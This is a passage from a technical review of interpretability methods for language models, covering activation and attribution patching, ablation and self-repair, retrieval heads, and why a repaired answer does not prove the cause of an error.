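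Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from language models. Patching the feed-forward layer in GPT-2 changed the answer as intended at most 4.2% of the time, which they consider a failure to find anything. In a separate experiment, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction may simply return the other fact's answer, so Wu and colleagues recommend fitting directions to many examples and testing them on new ones.

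That is good advice, but following it would not rule out the direction in the simple network, because that direction works for every value of $x$. For someone diagnosing an error, the disagreement over the word "illusion" matters less than whether the pathway was active in the failed run. In the example, $h_2$ was zero in both runs, so it cannot explain why their outputs differed.

More generally, interventions risk creating unnatural internal states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that several common methods, including DAS, produce vectors outside the range the model normally produces. Even combining one coordinate from each of two ordinary vectors can do this. If all natural vectors lie within a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1),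 which lies outside the circle. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate a dormant pathway.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to find out how often patches succeed in the wrong way. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and the researchers could disable them to see which successful patches had relied on them. With the pathways in place, they trained DAS on a task that required choosing "he" or "she". For the three more visible kinds of pathway, 81 to 100% of DAS's successful patches worked mainly through the planted pathway. Two common measures of how unnatural the patched vector was did worse than chance at identifying these cases.

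Liu and Chen's detector flagged at most 0.8% of successful patches in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. When they prevented DAS from using the most important directions in Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of successes on a grammar task. The detector is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range, so the low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are encouraging but not conclusive. The risk seems greatest when an algorithm searches for any direction that gives the desired answer, and copying a head's whole output from a real run involves no such search.

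Wu and colleagues' experiments also suggest that patching a direction within one head may be too narrow. They patched a single direction in the outputs of GPT-2's heads to try to change which name the model chose. Patching only the strongest known name mover head never worked, and they had to patch up to 11 heads in its layer to do about as well as patching the whole layer.

### Estimating patches with gradients

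Patching every component requires a separate run for each. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that estimates all the effects from one backward pass, which calculates how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each internal value:

$$\text{estimated effect} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

Here $M$ is the measure of the answer, such as the answer gap, $a$ is the component's value in the failed run, and $\delta$ is the change the patch would make. The estimate assumes that $M$ keeps changing at its initial rate throughout the patch.

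Attention easily violates this assumption. Suppose that patching an early head would raise a later head's query-key match for "blue" from 0 to 4, while the match for "red" stays at 4. The weight on "blue" would rise from 0.02 to 0.50, an increase of 0.48. But the estimate uses the slope at the starting point, which is only about 0.018 per unit, so it predicts an increase of 0.07. The early head would seem almost irrelevant to the lookup.

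In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the approximation with real patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects. They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, as in this example, not from the component itself. On the names task, one GPT-2 head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate, which was 4.4 times too small.

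A proposed correction adds a second-order term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$, where $H$ describes how the sensitivity changes. This moved the misranked head up to 12th. Applying the correction in five small steps reduced the error for Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to 4% on the names task, but only from 53% to 49% on factual questions. In one case, applying it in a single step more than doubled the error.

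Attribution patching is useful for screening many prompts or components, but a low score is not a good reason to rule out a head. For a single wrong answer from Llama-3.1-8B, patching each of the 1,024 heads individually takes one run per head, which is usually practical on a short prompt.

### Repairing an answer without transferring the computation

Researchers often describe what a head does, such as "this head selects the current value", as well as saying that it affects an answer. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested such descriptions in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. If a head's activation carries a computation, copying that activation into a different prompt should make the model perform the computation there.

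When Qwen2.5-7B added and subtracted clock times, removing a set of five heads damaged its answers, and a simple classifier could read information about the task from those heads. Restoring the leading head's own activation across the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head. Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. Copying it from another subtraction prompt raised that log-probability even more, by 1.338, so the patch had evidently changed something broader than the choice between adding and subtracting.

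In the main results, eight heads or sets of heads repaired most of the damage within the same prompt when their activations were restored, but none passed the transfer test. These failures do not rule out that some head carries a transferable computation, because Quirke did not test every combination of model and task, and the successful control experiments used different kinds of internal state from those in the heads.

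Repair in these experiments meant only that Quirke removed a head's activation and then put the same activation back. An investigator diagnosing the error on the code prompt would instead copy in a better activation from a successful run. A head that fails the transfer test could still have caused a particular wrong answer. But if its activation repairs only that prompt, the investigator has no basis for saying that the head selects current values in general or that the same fault explains the model's other errors.

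## Ablation and self-repair: why removing a head may change nothing

Patching a good value into a failed run shows whether restoring a lookup is enough to restore the right answer. Ablation instead tests whether the model still gives the wrong answer when the lookup contributes nothing. On the code prompt, an investigator might remove the head that seems to have fetched "red" and find that the model still answers "red". The head may nevertheless have contributed to the original error, because later parts of a model often compensate for a removal.

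### Three ways to remove a head

Researchers can replace the head's output with a vector of zeros (zero ablation), its average output over a set of reference prompts (mean ablation), or its output on a different prompt (resample ablation).

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zero, which is an arbitrary value. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that it gave noisy results in GPT-2 Small on the names task, the choice between "John" and "Mary". They suggest that later components may rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset, so zeroing the head disrupts them even if it was retrieving nothing useful.

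Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the reference prompts and removes whatever varies, so the choice of prompts matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Averaging over the original sentences would have kept the information that one name appears twice, which the model uses to find the answer. For the code prompt, an average over prompts with random colours would keep the information that a colour comes next but not which colour. An average over ordinary web text would remove both.

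Resample ablation has the opposite problem because it adds content from another prompt. If the code in that prompt is "green", the head may now promote "green".

None of these replacements is neutral by default. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe each one as a dose on a scale that runs between two matched prompts:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $v$ is the replacement value, $m$ is the midpoint between the component's values on the two prompts, and $\Delta$ is its value on the other prompt minus its value on this one. An untouched component has a dose of +1. A dose of 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 gives the component the other prompt's value. Suppose a neuron has a value of 4 on a true statement and 2 on a matched false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2(3 − 0)/(2 − 4) = −3. The ablation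 has therefore replaced the signal for "true" with a signal for "false" three times as strong as the one a false statement produces.

### Total effect and self-repair

An ablation measures a head's total effect, which includes the responses of later components, while the direct effect leaves them out. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the change in the answer and the change in the head's direct effect:

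$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

They apply the formula to the logit of the correct next word. The formula works equally well for the wrong answer's lead, which is the answer gap with its sign reversed. Suppose "red" leads "blue" by 2.5 in the failed run. One head contributes 2.0 of this lead and a later head 0.2. When the investigator ablates the first head, the later head's contribution rises to 1.6.

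1. The first head's direct effect changes by −2.0.
2. The later head's contribution changes by +1.4.
3. The lead becomes 2.5 − 2.0 + 1.4 = 1.9, a change of −0.6.
4. Self-repair is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4.

The first head's direct effect was four fifths of the lead of "red", and its total effect was about a quarter of that lead. Both numbers are correct because the direct effect measures what the head contributed in the failed run, while the total effect measures how the outcome would differ without it.

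### Backup heads and copy suppression

Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair by accident. They had identified the three name mover heads and removed all three at once to check that they had not missed any others. In intact runs, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong one's, and removing the heads lowered this difference by only 5%.

In the ablated model, they found other heads that now promoted the right name, and they called the eight with the largest direct effects backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these behaved much like name movers, two attended to both names equally and copied both, and two copied the wrong name. Someone who judged the original name movers by ablation alone would have concluded that they hardly mattered, even though they contributed most to the answer.

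*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains part of the effect. GPT-2 Small has heads that lower the logit of a word when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love". A copy suppression head responds to that prediction by attending back to "love" and lowering its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of one head's effect on ordinary web text.

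On the names task, two such heads lower the right name's score. If an investigator ablates the name movers, these heads have less to suppress, and the right name recovers some of its lead. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair to them. Backup heads, by contrast, attend more to a name when the name movers are no longer promoting it. What triggers this is unclear. Deleting the direction that represents the right name from the backup heads' input made little difference to most of them.

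Copy suppression can also make attention maps misleading. In a failed run on the code prompt, the earlier layers may already favour "red". A suppression head would then attend strongly to "red" because the model favours it, and would lower its score. Ablating the head would probably increase the lead of "red", even though the head would look like the cause of the error on an attention map.

### The hydra effect

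Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed that dropout is not required. McGrath's team studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, trained without dropout, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated whole attention layers, using replacement values from 15 other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's top answer.

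McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, removing a layer did less damage than losing its direct effect alone would cause, even though later layers also lost an input. In one example, they ablated the attention in layer 18, and the attention in layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. They named this the hydra effect. For the middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, where the pattern was most regular, compensation explained 92% of the variance in downstream changes.

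However, compensation by other heads is only one of the two effects that McGrath and colleagues measured. The other involves late feed-forward layers, which tend to lower the score of the model's top answer. They call this erasure. When an attention layer stops promoting that answer, the feed-forward layers lower its score less. Attention accounts for more of the response when an early layer is ablated, but at layer 23 almost all of the response is reduced erasure. The 92% therefore does not mean that other heads took over the work.

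A small example based on their toy model shows why this matters for blame. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the lead of "red".

| | Head | Later component | Net addition to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact run | +2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Erasure, head ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, intact run | +2.0 | 0 | +2.0 |
| Backup, head ablated | 0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |

In both cases, the ablation leaves the output unchanged and the formula gives a self-repair of 2.0. With erasure, the head's push towards "red" never reached the answer, so the head did not contribute to the error. With a backup, the head produced the error in the failed run, but another component would have produced it if the head had not. To tell the two cases apart, the investigator has to check which later components changed, and whether they were already lowering "red" before the ablation or began to raise it only afterwards.

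Nearly all of this evidence comes from prompts that models answer correctly. But McGrath and colleagues tracked the model's top answer, whether or not it was correct, and copy suppression on web text often lowers the probability of words that would have been wrong. The same responses therefore probably occur when the top answer is an error, though they may not be equally strong.

### Self-repair of single heads

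Removing a whole layer is drastic, so Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text. They ablated each head in Pythia-1B in turn by resampling, using a million tokens, and repeated the experiment on other models, sometimes with fewer tokens. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. On average, the model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers.

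Self-repair varies widely around these averages. For the same head, it might be negligible on one token and exceed the head's whole contribution on another, so that ablating the head improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had large direct effects, but these had no clear relation to the damage from removing it. An investigator who knows that self-repair usually restores, say, half of a head's contribution therefore still cannot correct the ablation result for one particular wrong answer.

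Some self-repair requires no response from any later component, because an ablation can change the divisor in the final normalization. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the model usually makes the final vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, then for a head with nothing after it:

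$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the right word has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate this effect at roughly 30%, but they describe that figure as a share of the head's direct effect in one place and as a share of the self-repair in another. They treat it as a sign that the effect is real, not as a precise measurement. Zero ablation changes the divisor most reliably. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 100% of the selected tokens with zero ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 91% with resampling.

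Normalization matters much less for the gap between two answers' logits than for a single logit. In the earlier example, removing the head's 2.0 without any response leaves a lead of 0.5, which a 2% change in the divisor raises to 0.51. Rescaling multiplies both answers' logits by the same factor (apart from any constant terms), so it cannot change which one leads. This may be partly why Ahmad and colleagues, who measured the difference between two answers, found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked.

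A few neurons in the feed-forward layers account for much of the remaining self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that suppress the word a head is promoting, and that suppress it less when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most active neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The repairing neurons differ between prompts, so an investigator could not list them once and switch them off. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

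### Opposition that exists before the ablation

Two papers from autumn 2026 indicate that much of the response to removing a head is a release of opposition that was already present. The word "repair" may therefore mislead, because it suggests that the model detects damage and reacts to it.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what different layers add to the residual stream in runs without ablation. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer partly reverses what the previous one added, mainly in the first two thirds of the model. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers' contributions was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show this pattern. In OLMo, it was absent early in training and developed later.

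They then changed the size of one layer's contribution before the next layer read it. Doubling the contribution strengthened the next layer's opposition and shrinking it weakened the opposition, in a nearly linear relationship. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer sometimes added some of the missing content itself. An ablation could therefore appear to trigger a repair when the next layer is only continuing its usual linear response. Patrawala and colleagues caution that complete removal puts a model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the switch from opposing the content to adding it may have a different cause.

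Ahmad and colleagues make the stronger claim that self-repair in general is such a release. They asked four models whether short factual statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then changed those neurons' signal in steps and measured the contribution of components further downstream, which followed a straight line:

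$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

$E_r$ is component $r$'s contribution to the right answer, $\lambda$ is the dose, and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, meaning it contributes more to the right answer as the original signal weakens. In Gemma, one counterweight's contribution rose from −2.1 in the ordinary run to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal. Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights.

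This is a good argument against imagining a dedicated repair system, but it rests mainly on one kind of question. The line also holds only for doses within the range of normal activations, and zero ablation often falls outside that range. The disagreement is partly about words, since a counterweight that goes from −2.1 to +3.9 ends up supporting the answer, whatever we call the process. The argument is useful to an investigator because it leads to a better experiment, which is to weaken a suspected head in steps and measure how later components respond at each step. Deleting the head gives only one measurement, at a dose the investigator did not choose.

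How much a model compensates for the loss of a head also depends on its size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) zeroed the heads that fetch the right name in six Pythia models and compared the models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 to the answer gap. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, made up about 0.55, so its answers became slightly better. The largest, with 12 billion, still lost about 0.38. One reason is that suppression heads lower the right name by about 1.1 in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest has less suppression to release. At least on this task, an ablation that changes nothing is therefore weaker evidence that a head was unimportant in a small model, although researchers often choose small models because they are easier to study.

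### What one ablation shows about a wrong answer

If the answer is still "red" after a head is removed, the head may have been inactive, a later layer may have cancelled its contribution, or another component may have replaced it. Measuring the head's direct effect first helps distinguish these cases. The heads that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues switched off without hurting accuracy mostly had very small outputs, so there was little to repair. If a head has a large direct effect towards "red" but a negligible total effect, the ablation does not rule it out as a contributor to the error.

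A null result shows only that the model can still give the wrong answer without this head, given how the rest of the model responds to its removal. This counts against the claim, in the investigator's original sentence, that no other component would have produced the same error. It leaves open whether this head produced the error in the original run.

An ablation that changes the answer can also mislead. Rushing and Nanda use the term "downstream breakage" for cases where later components perform worse after an ablation than the loss of the head's own contribution would explain. Suppose the model switches from "red" to "blue" after the ablation. The head may have been supplying "red". But the ablation may instead have damaged the model's general ability to compare assignments, so it falls back on the last colour in the text, which here is the correct answer, "blue".

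Testing the ablation on other prompts can help distinguish these explanations. If it makes the model fail on prompts it used to answer correctly, or raises the last colour's logit even where an earlier colour is right, the new answer is poor evidence that the ablation repaired the lookup. Checking the two logits separately also helps, as it does with patching.

### Remedies and their limits

If one head can replace another, removing both should reveal what they do, but it is hard to choose which heads to remove together. The heads of Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million sets of three. Wang and colleagues searched for sets in GPT-2 Small to check whether their 26-head explanation of the names task was complete. They removed the same heads from the full model and from a version reduced to those 26, then compared the scores. The scores differed little when they removed random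 sets or whole classes of heads. They then built sets one head at a time, choosing heads to make the difference as large as possible, and found sets where the difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original score. Their explanation had therefore missed components that could do the task.

Removing more components at once also does more damage to the model. GPT-2 Small could still do the names task when any one of its feed-forward layers after the first was removed, but not when all of those layers were removed. That failure does not show that the layers hold backup copies of the lookup, because a model without them can do very little.

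An investigator can hold later components at the values they had in the intact run, so that they cannot respond to the head's removal. Freezing all of them measures only the head's direct effect and misses everything it does through other heads. Gupta and colleagues found that freezing only the components that repair the damage can overestimate the head's contribution. They removed heads with a known contribution to the answer gap and measured the loss with later heads free, with selected backup heads frozen, and with suppression heads frozen as well.

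| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Loss, later heads free | Loss, backup heads frozen | Loss, backup and suppression heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

If freezing only removed self-repair, the last column would match the contribution removed. The two are close in the smallest model, but in the 2.8B model the loss is twice the contribution removed. The components left unfrozen receive a mix of frozen and damaged values that no prompt would produce, and their outputs may add to the loss.

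Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, limits the disturbance to one later component, so it may miss effects that travel by another route. When Gupta and colleagues removed the fetching heads' output only from the inputs of selected backup heads, those backup heads hardly responded. They did respond when the fetching heads were ablated completely, evidently because other components had changed.

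**Cutting single attention edges.** The narrowest removal stops one position from attending to another. The investigator sets the query-key score for that pair to minus infinity, which makes its attention weight zero. He and colleagues used this kind of removal to stop the words around a name from attending to it. For the code prompt, it tests whether the answer depends on the final position reading "red" through a given head, while the head can still read everything else.

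The result is hard to interpret because the head's remaining weights grow after the cut. Suppose a head has weights of 0.7 on "red", 0.1 on "blue" and 0.2 on the start token. Cutting "red" raises the weight on "blue" to 0.33. If the answer becomes right, the cause could be the loss of "red", the larger weight on "blue", or both. Leaving the other weights unchanged would avoid this, but the head's weights would then sum to 0.3, which never happens in ordinary use. Other heads can also still attend to "red", and positions after "red" may have picked up its content earlier.

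Every ablation disturbs a model somewhat, so ablating the suspected heads should have a larger effect than ablating an equal number of other heads. Those other heads should come from the same layers and have outputs of similar size, because removing an inactive head from an early layer disturbs the model much less.

### Retrieval heads

Work on retrieval heads combines attention maps with several of these precautions. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (Patel, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which Wenhao Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024. Researchers hide a sentence in a long, unrelated text and ask a question that the model can answer only from that sentence. Each time the model writes a token of the sentence, they check whether a head's strongest attention falls on the same token in the text. The head's retrieval score is the number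 of matches divided by the number of tokens in the sentence.

A high retrieval score means only that a head attends to a word while the model copies it. The head might have caused the copying, suppressed the word, or had no effect. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a similar study of a model for tabular data, found two heads in the first layer with almost equally concentrated attention, but only one had a large effect when ablated. Researchers therefore use the retrieval score to choose candidate heads, then mask those heads to test their effect.

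Patel and colleagues masked 25 heads at a time in two models and measured accuracy on a multiple-choice exam in five languages. They compared the effects of masking retrieval heads, random heads, and what they call retrieval-transition heads, which attend to a word in one language while the model generates its equivalent in another.

| Average accuracy (%) | No masking | Random heads | Retrieval heads | Retrieval-transition heads |
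|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.6 | 36.1 | 28.8 | 17.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3 | 25.5 | 12.1 | 8.6 |

Masking the retrieval heads hurt performance much more than masking random heads, so in this case attention was a useful guide to which heads the models needed. But masking random heads also lowered Llama's score, by 3.8 points on average and 8.0 points in German. Masking the retrieval heads lowered the German score by 18.2 points, and without the comparison, that whole drop would have seemed to come from the loss of retrieval.

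The random heads were also not matched to the retrieval heads by layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, 18 of the 50 highest-scoring retrieval heads are in the last three of its 28 layers, where a random selection of 50 would have about five. Part of the remaining difference may come from masking heads close to the output, regardless of what those heads do. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads would settle this.

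Even with a perfect control, the experiment would show only that a group of heads helps these models give right answers. Explaining an error requires a different measurement, because a head that usually retrieves the right item may or may not have retrieved the wrong one on the failed prompt. The investigator would have to mask the suspected heads in the failed run and check whether the lead of "red" shrinks more than it does when matched heads are masked. Even if it does, the test cannot show what the model would have answered if the suspected heads had attended to the right place, because masking also stops them from fetching "blue".

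## Correcting the lookup: what a repaired answer shows about the cause

An investigator can rerun the failed prompt, correct only the suspected head's lookup so that it retrieves the right value, and see whether the model now answers correctly. This counterfactual correction is the most direct test of the fourth claim in the investigator's sentence, that the answer would have been right if the lookup had gone differently. A repaired answer is easy to over-interpret, though, because many changes can fix an error without correcting its cause.

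### Making the correction

Suppose a late head in the failed run puts 0.7 of its weight on "red", 0.1 on "blue" and 0.2 on the start token. At full weight, "red" would add −4 to the answer gap, "blue" +4 and the start token nothing, so the head contributes −2.4. The total answer gap in this run is −2. The investigator swaps the weights on "red" and "blue", keeps everything before the head the same and reruns the later layers. The head now contributes +2.4. If the later layers' contributions don't change, the gap rises by 4.8 to +2.8 and the model answers "blue".

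Moving only 0.2 of the weight from "red" to "blue" raises the gap by 1.6, to −0.4, and the answer is still "red". So whether the answer would have been right if the head had attended to "blue" depends on how much attention the investigator moves. The investigator can take a sensible amount from matched successful runs. If the head normally gives "blue" about 0.3 of its weight when the model succeeds, the full swap is a bigger correction than the head normally makes by itself, so its success does not explain the failure.

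The change also has to affect only the intended head, which is easy to get wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines a natural way of coding "zero out this head" that sets part of the attention layer's output to zero. The output projection has already mixed the heads together by then, so the code removes part of every head's contribution. On a copying task, the effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.06 with those from a correct version, and the two versions had none of their five most important heads in common.

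### Why a repair is not a diagnosis

The investigator knows the right answer and chooses a change that favours it. A late head writes almost directly to the logits, so a strong enough push towards "blue" will repair the answer wherever the error arose. In this made-up example, the suspected head behaves identically in both runs, and another component accounts for the whole difference between them:

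| | Suspected head | Other component | Answer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful run | −2.4 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Failed run | −2.4 | +0.4 | −2.0 |
| Failed run, head corrected | +2.4 | +0.4 | +2.8 |

Correcting the head repairs the answer, so the fourth claim is true. The first claim, that the head attended to the wrong place, is false when judged against successful runs, because the head attends to "red" in those too. Someone trying to understand the failure should look at the other component.

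Several controls help to separate a repair of the fault from a push in the right direction:

| Control | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Move the same amount of weight to a random position, or add a random vector of the same length | The preference for "red" is so weak that any disturbance overturns it |
| Make the same correction at other heads, or at the same head when it is working at another position | Many places can push the model towards "blue" |
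| In a successful run, move the weight from "blue" to "red" | The answer stays right, so the head's choice doesn't decide the outcome there |
| Apply the same rule to prompts the model already answers correctly | The change breaks other answers |

The last control works only if the rule doesn't use the known answer. A rule such as "attend to the right value" is very unlikely to damage an answer that is already right, whereas "attend to the last colour in the text" can damage one when the prompt asks for the first colour.

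An ablation result can pass some controls and fail others. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ablating any of five heads did more damage than ablating random heads or heads from the same layers, and this held on new prompts. But it was unclear whether the heads mattered specifically for the task. When the researchers compared damage on the task with damage on unrelated arithmetic, the five heads differed only weakly from random ones (p = 0.078), and less in a rerun planned in advance (p = 0.274).

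The most striking failure came from the control with other heads. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) re-examined an earlier finding that 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, control whether it answers truthfully. The earlier researchers had chosen the heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. To each head's output, they then added a vector pointing from the average for false answers towards the average for true ones, and the model became more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this with 16 random sets of 16 heads and found that editing the chosen heads improved truthfulness much more, which at first seemed to support the earlier finding.

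Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple vector with the best edit they could find, which they trained to favour truthful answers. At the chosen heads, the trained edit worked about as well as one with no restriction on which heads it could change. It often worked just as well at the random heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them were enough on their own. None of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. They suggest the chosen heads looked special in the first test because the choice of heads and the simple edit relied on the same statistics.

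This is strong evidence against inferring a location from a successful edit, at least when training has optimised the edit. It applies less directly to a redirected lookup, because a redirected head can only pass on what some position already holds, whereas a trained edit can add whatever vector works best. The evidence also concerns truthfulness, which is a general tendency, while a lookup fetches one particular item. Even so, "blue" is printed in the code prompt, so any late head that copies what it reads will push towards "blue" when an investigator points it there. The comparison heads should therefore be ones that copy tokens, since comparing against heads that copy nothing makes the test too easy to pass.

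### Where a fact is and where to change it

The difference between repairing an error and locating its cause first attracted wide notice in work on stored facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* had introduced causal tracing, a method for finding facts, and ROME, a method for rewriting them. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject to create the failed run, then finds the fact by patching. ROME rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one feed-forward layer. The tracing results guided the choice of layer, and the edits worked, which seemed to support both methods.

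*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing predicts, fact by fact, where an edit will succeed. The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly, and used ROME to replace each with a false one at several layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing result for each fact and layer raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful where tracing had found more of the fact (a correlation of −0.13).

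ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. The 0.1% is therefore weaker evidence against tracing than it looks. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the layer explained much less of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

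Hase and colleagues think tracing answers a different question from editing, not that it is wrong. Tracing concerns where a model carries a fact during a run, while editing concerns where a change would alter the output. An edit at one layer may override what the model has accumulated at others. Tracing may also miss some causes if they are redundant, as in the cases Mueller describes. Wang and Veitch's result is a more serious problem than either of these, because it removes the evidence that a successful edit seemed to give for where a fact is located.

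### Running a step again

A repair can also come from inside the failed run. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied two-step questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to find John Lennon first and then Yoko Ono. They selected cases where the model answered each step correctly when asked separately but got the combined question wrong.

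Biran and colleagues propose that the model sometimes fails because it finishes the first step too late, leaving the second step to later layers that may not contain the necessary knowledge. To test this, they used back-patching, which copies the vector at one position from a later layer into an earlier layer on the same prompt and continues from there, effectively giving the model extra layers. Across six models, 32 to 66% of the wrong answers became right for at least one choice of the two layers.

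The copied vector comes from the failed run, so a successful run can't have supplied the answer, which is an advantage over ordinary patching. The weakness is that the researchers counted a question as repaired if "at least one choice" of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has up to 496 pairs to try. If each pair had an independent 0.2% chance of producing the right answer by accident, at least one would succeed on 63% of questions. The pairs are not independent and nobody knows the accidental rate, so this doesn't estimate how many repairs were spurious, but it does show why the same search with random vectors would be a useful comparison.

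Biran and colleagues also report that back-patching preserved 100% of the answers that were already correct. The layers could again be chosen separately for each question, so this result shows only that each answer stayed correct under at least one pair of layers. Testing whether back-patching damages correct answers would require choosing one pair of layers on some questions and applying it unchanged to others.

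Other evidence fits their explanation, though not perfectly. They used a decoding method in which the model describes a vector's content in words, and recorded the first layer where the description gave the intermediate name. In four of the six models, the name appeared later on average in failed questions than in successful ones (layer 11.9 against 8.9 in LLaMA 3 8B), while in the other two it appeared slightly earlier. The successful repairs also clustered in particular layers, which chance would not explain. However, the same decoding method found the right final answer at the last position in 33 to 65% of the failed questions. In some of those, back-patching may have strengthened an answer the model had already found, which would suggest that the fault came after the second step rather than from a late first step.

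### The right value present, the wrong value chosen

Karim and colleagues' work on assigned variables uses a probe, patching and a repair, but these come from different set-ups, so they do not form a single diagnosis. "Distance" here is the length of the filler text after each assignment.

| Test | Model | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the final vector, errors where the model chose a wrong candidate | Qwen2.5-3B | 256 tokens | Recovers the right value on 74% (chance is about 2%) |
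| The same probe | Qwen2.5-3B | 512 tokens | 39% |
| Patching one late layer's output at a time | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 256 tokens | Best attention layer recovers 18% of the gap |
| Restating the right assignment every 128 tokens | Qwen2.5-3B | 1,024 tokens | Accuracy goes from 0 of 400 to 399 of 400 |

Only attention moves information between positions, so if a probe can identify the right value from the final position's vector, at least one head must have brought that information there. On most of these errors, then, the model fetched at least some information about the right value. The vector probably held traces of both values, with the wrong one having more influence on the output. The information about the right value also arrived late, since a probe halfway through the model recovered it only 8% of the time. The head that brought the wrong value remains unidentified.

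For the patching, Karim and colleagues built pairs of prompts with the same assignments but different filler. The filler was random in the successful prompt and repeated the wrong value 12 times in the failed one. They copied the output of each attention or feed-forward layer from the successful run into the failed one. In their summary of the results, late attention layers restored the right value and late feed-forward layers corrupted it.

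In Qwen, the best attention layer recovered 18% of the gap between the runs. On a related task, the best layer recovered 23% in a Llama model and 36% in a Gemma model. Late attention therefore contributes to the gap, though no single layer accounts for most of it.

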